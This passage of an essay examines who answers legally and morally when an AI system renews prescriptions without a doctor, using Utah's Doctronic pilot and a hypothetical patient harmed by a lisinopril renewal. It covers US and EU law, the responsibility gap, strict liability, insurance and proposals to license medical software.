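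The same doctor is therefore practising medicine under the company's terms, but is exempt from professional discipline for it. The exemption applies only if the doctor doesn't interact directly with the patient or another healthcare provider, which gives the doctor a reason to stay out of the case. If the named prescriber phoned the woman to ask about her kidneys, the ordinary rules would apply again.

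The exemption is justified because it would be unfair to take away a doctor's licence over a request she never saw and the state had agreed she needn't see. But the state hasn't put anyone else in her place. It can't suspend anyone's licence for deciding to leave laboratory results out of the system, because nobody needed a licence to make that decision.

The state can still punish Doctronic by ending the trial, which it may do at any time and for any reason. The company would then lose its protection. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand a plan to correct the failure and cancel the agreement if the plan isn't good enough. Ending the trial would protect future patients, but how it affects the people who designed the system depends on the company.

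### Who can explain and correct the mistake

The woman might find it harder to get an explanation than to get money. Utah's telehealth law normally requires providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients, but the agreement exempts Doctronic's AI from this duty. The company did promise to log every decision point. It now also promises to keep prescription-renewal records when it deletes a user's account, whereas an earlier version of its *Terms of Service* provided for deleting the user's content. The woman may have a right to the log under other laws, such as federal privacy law, but Doctronic doesn't promise to give it to her in the part of its current terms on renewals.

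If she does see the log, she should be able to understand quite well what happened in her case. It would show that she was asked whether she had had her blood tests, that she said yes, and that the system had no result to check. That may be a clearer account than a tired doctor could give of one renewal among hundreds. A log would explain much less if the model had received the potassium result and failed to take it into account. An engineer could then show what the model received and produced, but might not be able to explain why it produced that output.

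An autonomous system could improve only one part of accountability, which is correction. Doctronic could block lisinopril renewals at once for all patients without a recent potassium result, but only after somebody had connected the woman's collapse to the renewal.

### May software renew a prescription at all?

Federal law could complicate the question of blame in Utah. The federal statute on refills requires authorisation by a prescriber, defined as a "practitioner licensed by law". Sara Gerke told Technology Networks that the plain meaning is a licensed human, so Utah's trial might be breaking federal law. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* notes that pharmacists generally can't renew prescriptions either, despite years of training in medicines.

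Utah can't waive this requirement, because Congress made it. Under Utah Code's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* (2026), the state's AI office can temporarily relax rules only together with the state agencies concerned. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* reports that Gerke, Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh also raise the problem of misbranding. Under the federal statute, a prescription drug is misbranded if a pharmacy dispenses it without a valid prescription. The pharmacy in the woman's case might therefore have broken the law by trusting a renewal that the state had told it to accept.

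Under Doctronic's terms, each renewal names a licensed doctor as prescriber and follows that doctor's protocol, so the doctor could be the one who answers for a wrong decision. Clinics already renew prescriptions under protocols without a doctor looking at each one. The dispute is about what counts as authorising a renewal. A doctor who writes "renew lisinopril if potassium was normal within the past year" has decided for every patient who meets that condition. If a language model also judges whether a patient's vague answers are cause for concern, part of the decision is no longer the doctor's. Doctronic's earlier terms placed renewals under the doctor's "supervision", but the current terms omit that word.

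The system may also be a medical device, which would typically need the FDA's permission before patients could use it. Gerke says the system doesn't appear to have gone through such a review. UpDoc's maker, by contrast, obtained FDA clearance for its insulin software.

Congress has exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, and the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. To qualify, software must support a healthcare professional who can independently review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on the software. The revision relaxed the FDA's approach to software that offers only one recommendation, but a professional must still be able to judge that recommendation. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients.

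Doctronic's system might nearly qualify in the trial's first phase, when a doctor reviews each recommendation. The argument that it qualifies becomes much weaker once renewals go straight to the pharmacy, because no professional considers the reasons before the decision takes effect. Removing the reviewer may therefore change the software's legal status even if the software itself stays the same.

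Much administrative software isn't a medical device, so the company could also argue that renewing prescriptions is clerical. Its proposal to Utah refers to "repetitive administrative tasks", but it also describes questions that mirror "the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow". The second description fits the failing-kidney case better, because the mistake there was clinical.

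In July 2026, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* reported that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah had waived its requirements and the FDA had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. This lets the trial continue without making it lawful. The FDA could change its mind, and even if it doesn't, the woman's lawyer could argue that the renewal was illegal.

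A bill in Congress would settle part of the question. U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), or H.R. 238, would let AI count as a licensed practitioner if a state statute authorised it to prescribe the drug concerned and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised the technology. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill on 7 January 2025. A similar bill of his died in committee in the previous Congress without discussion, according to the Office of Representative David Schweikert's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025). H.R. 238 was still a proposal when Gerke discussed the Utah trial in 2026, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

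The bill would not cover Doctronic's current system, because the FDA hasn't authorised it. Utah would probably also need a new law, since its present one lets officials waive rules but doesn't name AI as a prescriber of any drug. The bill would let software prescribe as a practitioner does, but it wouldn't assign a practitioner's duties to any person, and it doesn't specify who would compensate the woman or discipline anyone.

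### Europe's rules on oversight and liability

The European Union deals with oversight in one law and compensation in another. Its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, ignore the system's output and stop it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, medical AI generally counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it.

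None of this requires a human to approve each decision. The Act requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and use. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act has no such rule for prescriptions. A company could therefore argue that monitoring the system, checking a sample of its decisions and having a stop button are enough. EU data protection law separately limits fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

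The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

The new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

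If the woman lived in an EU country, she could argue that people are entitled to expect a renewal service to check the kidneys of someone taking lisinopril. A court could order the company to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the company refused. If the system's complexity made her case excessively difficult to prove, the court could presume a defect or a causal link once she had shown it was likely. The company couldn't use its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability under the directive, so a clause like Doctronic's insurance limit wouldn't affect her claim.

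The directive still leaves some gaps. In many countries, a company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence wouldn't help the company in the woman's case, since doctors have long known that lisinopril can raise potassium, but it might help with a failure that no test had revealed. The directive also excludes information as such from its definition of a product, so lawyers may argue about whether it covers a chatbot that only gives a patient bad advice about ibuprofen.

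### Is anyone fairly to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines create cases in which nobody can fairly be held responsible. On his account, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned as well as on what its makers wrote, so its makers and users may not be able to predict or control it. If they can't, it is unfair to blame them, and the machine can't take the blame either. In his view, society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

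The argument doesn't fit the woman's case very well. People chose to design the system to work without laboratory results, and other people approved that design. Anyone could have predicted that such a system would renew lisinopril for some patients with failing kidneys, even though nobody at Doctronic could have predicted that it would renew this woman's tablets on that day in September.

Suppose instead that the system had the potassium result and had handled 30,000 similar cases correctly, but ignored the result this time for reasons no engineer can find. This is much closer to what Matthias had in mind. One reply is that the company still chose to release a system it knew would sometimes fail unpredictably. Drug companies make a similar choice when they sell a drug they know will injure the liver of one patient in 10,000, and nobody thinks that not knowing which patient frees them from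 all responsibility.

Matthias could answer that the company is then responsible for releasing the system, not for the decision that injured the woman. If the company tested the system properly and it harms fewer people than doctors do, releasing it may have been right. That seems correct, and some harms may be nobody's fault. But medicine already has many harms like that. A careful doctor can prescribe the right drug and the patient can still die of a rare reaction. The family may need an explanation and financial help even though nobody did anything wrong.

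Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

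A doctor who approves a renewal every twelve seconds is in this position. If she misses the woman's potassium result, people can say that a doctor approved the renewal and forget that somebody else decided how many she had to approve in an hour and whether she could see the result. The named prescriber in Doctronic's third phase has even less control, because she may never see the request. Utah's exemption protects her from discipline but not from a malpractice claim. The company's terms define the renewal as her practice of medicine, so Doctronic could try to blame her.

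Elish's argument therefore counts against a common reason for keeping a human reviewer, which is to have someone to blame. An institution that keeps a doctor mainly for that reason should either give her enough time and information to make the decision or accept the blame itself.

### Strict liability and insurance

A legislature could avoid the need to establish who was at fault by making the company that sells the system strictly liable, so that it pays whenever the system causes an injury, even if no one was careless. The company chose to sell the system, earns money from it and is best placed to make it safer. It can also spread the cost of compensation over all its users.

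Strict liability would give the company a financial reason to send risky cases to a doctor. Suppose an average injury costs $500,000. If one renewal in 10,000 causes such an injury, the company has to set aside $50 per renewal, far more than the $4 that Doctronic charges. Even with no other costs, a $4 fee would cover injuries only if they occurred in no more than one in 125,000 renewals. The company might then decide to renew statins automatically but send patients on apixaban to a doctor, without a regulator requiring it.

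Compulsory insurance would help ensure that there is money to compensate injured patients. Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic already carries malpractice insurance, but a law could set a minimum amount that grows with the number of patients. An insurer could also refuse to cover lisinopril renewals unless the system checks potassium results, which would correct the flaw before anyone was hurt.

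Insurers need data to set a price, however. Doctronic's system completed fewer than 600 renewals from January to September 2026. Even if 600 patients had taken their tablets without an injury, the true injury rate could be as high as one in 200 by the rule of three. At that rate, injuries would cost $2,500 per renewal. The right premium could be anywhere from almost nothing to that figure, and an insurer that guessed too low would make a dangerous service look cheaper than it is.

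Many injured patients also never claim compensation. If only one in ten realises that the renewal caused her injury, the $50 cost falls to $5, and the company has much less reason to improve. Strict liability works better for sudden, obvious harm than for slow kidney damage, so it needs to be combined with active follow-up of patients.

Different rules for software and doctors could also favour the more dangerous of the two. Suppose doctors injure 10 patients in 100,000 renewals but only two can prove carelessness, while a system injures five and its maker must compensate all of them. The doctors' clinic pays for two injuries and the maker for five, although the system is twice as safe. One solution is to compensate every injured patient without requiring proof of fault. New Zealand does this for injuries caused by medical treatment, and a separate official there handles complaints about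 the quality of care.

### A licence for software

Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license", as Nonalgorithmic reports. Bressman and colleagues have proposed licensing AI systems much as clinicians are licensed. A licence can limit what its holder does, require supervised practice first, and be suspended if the holder proves unsafe.

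A licence for Doctronic might cover statins but not apixaban, and require a new test before the company could use a new version of its model. It could also restore some of the power that the state's agreement took from the Utah Medical Licensing Board, and involve the board from the start.

The threat of losing a licence works differently for a model than for a doctor. A doctor has a strong personal reason to be careful because she may lose her livelihood, but for a model the threat works only through the company's income. Suspending a widely used model would also be much more disruptive than suspending a doctor. If 100,000 patients relied on it for renewals, a regulator might hesitate to suspend it because many of them would run out of medicine. A licence should therefore require the company to have enough doctors on call to take over, at least for drugs that are dangerous to miss.

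### Is compensation enough?

A defender of automation could say that a system which pays its victims promptly is better than a doctor whose patients have to sue. That is true for covering the hospital bill, and many people would also prefer a fast payment to spending years trying to prove that somebody was careless.

But paying for injuries doesn't always lead a company to prevent them. Suppose the missing potassium results injure two patients a year, at a total cost of $1 million, and obtaining the results would cost $3 million. A company that looks only at its costs will leave the flaw in place and pay. An economist might defend that choice if $1 million reflected the harm, but a court's award is a poor measure of what a dead patient lost, and the patients never agreed to the exchange. Patients therefore also need a regulator that can order the company to correct the flaw.

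A payment also does not give the woman an explanation. She needs to know that the hospital found her kidneys failing in July, because this affects which other drugs she can take. If the company settles privately without explaining what happened, her own doctor may prescribe another drug that harms her kidneys.

It is harder to say whether anyone must also face discipline. If discipline is meant to protect future patients, suspending the software may work better than punishing a person. But people may also want someone to acknowledge a wrong, and an apology generated by the system that renewed the tablets would not satisfy many of them. Anyone who made a careless decision, such as ignoring repeated warnings about missing test results, should not escape discipline just because software carried it out.

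The critics argue that a human should stay because someone must be answerable for each decision. But being answerable doesn't require examining every renewal. Drug manufacturers in the EU, for example, must already have a named expert, called a Qualified Person, who certifies each batch before release and is personally answerable for it. She doesn't inspect every tablet, but she can see the test results for the batch and refuse to release it.

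A renewal service could have a similar person certify each version of its software and each drug on its list. She would need access to the error reports, the authority to remove lisinopril from the list, and a licence she could lose. The woman with failing kidneys could then ask the person who certified the system why it was allowed to renew her tablets without the July result.
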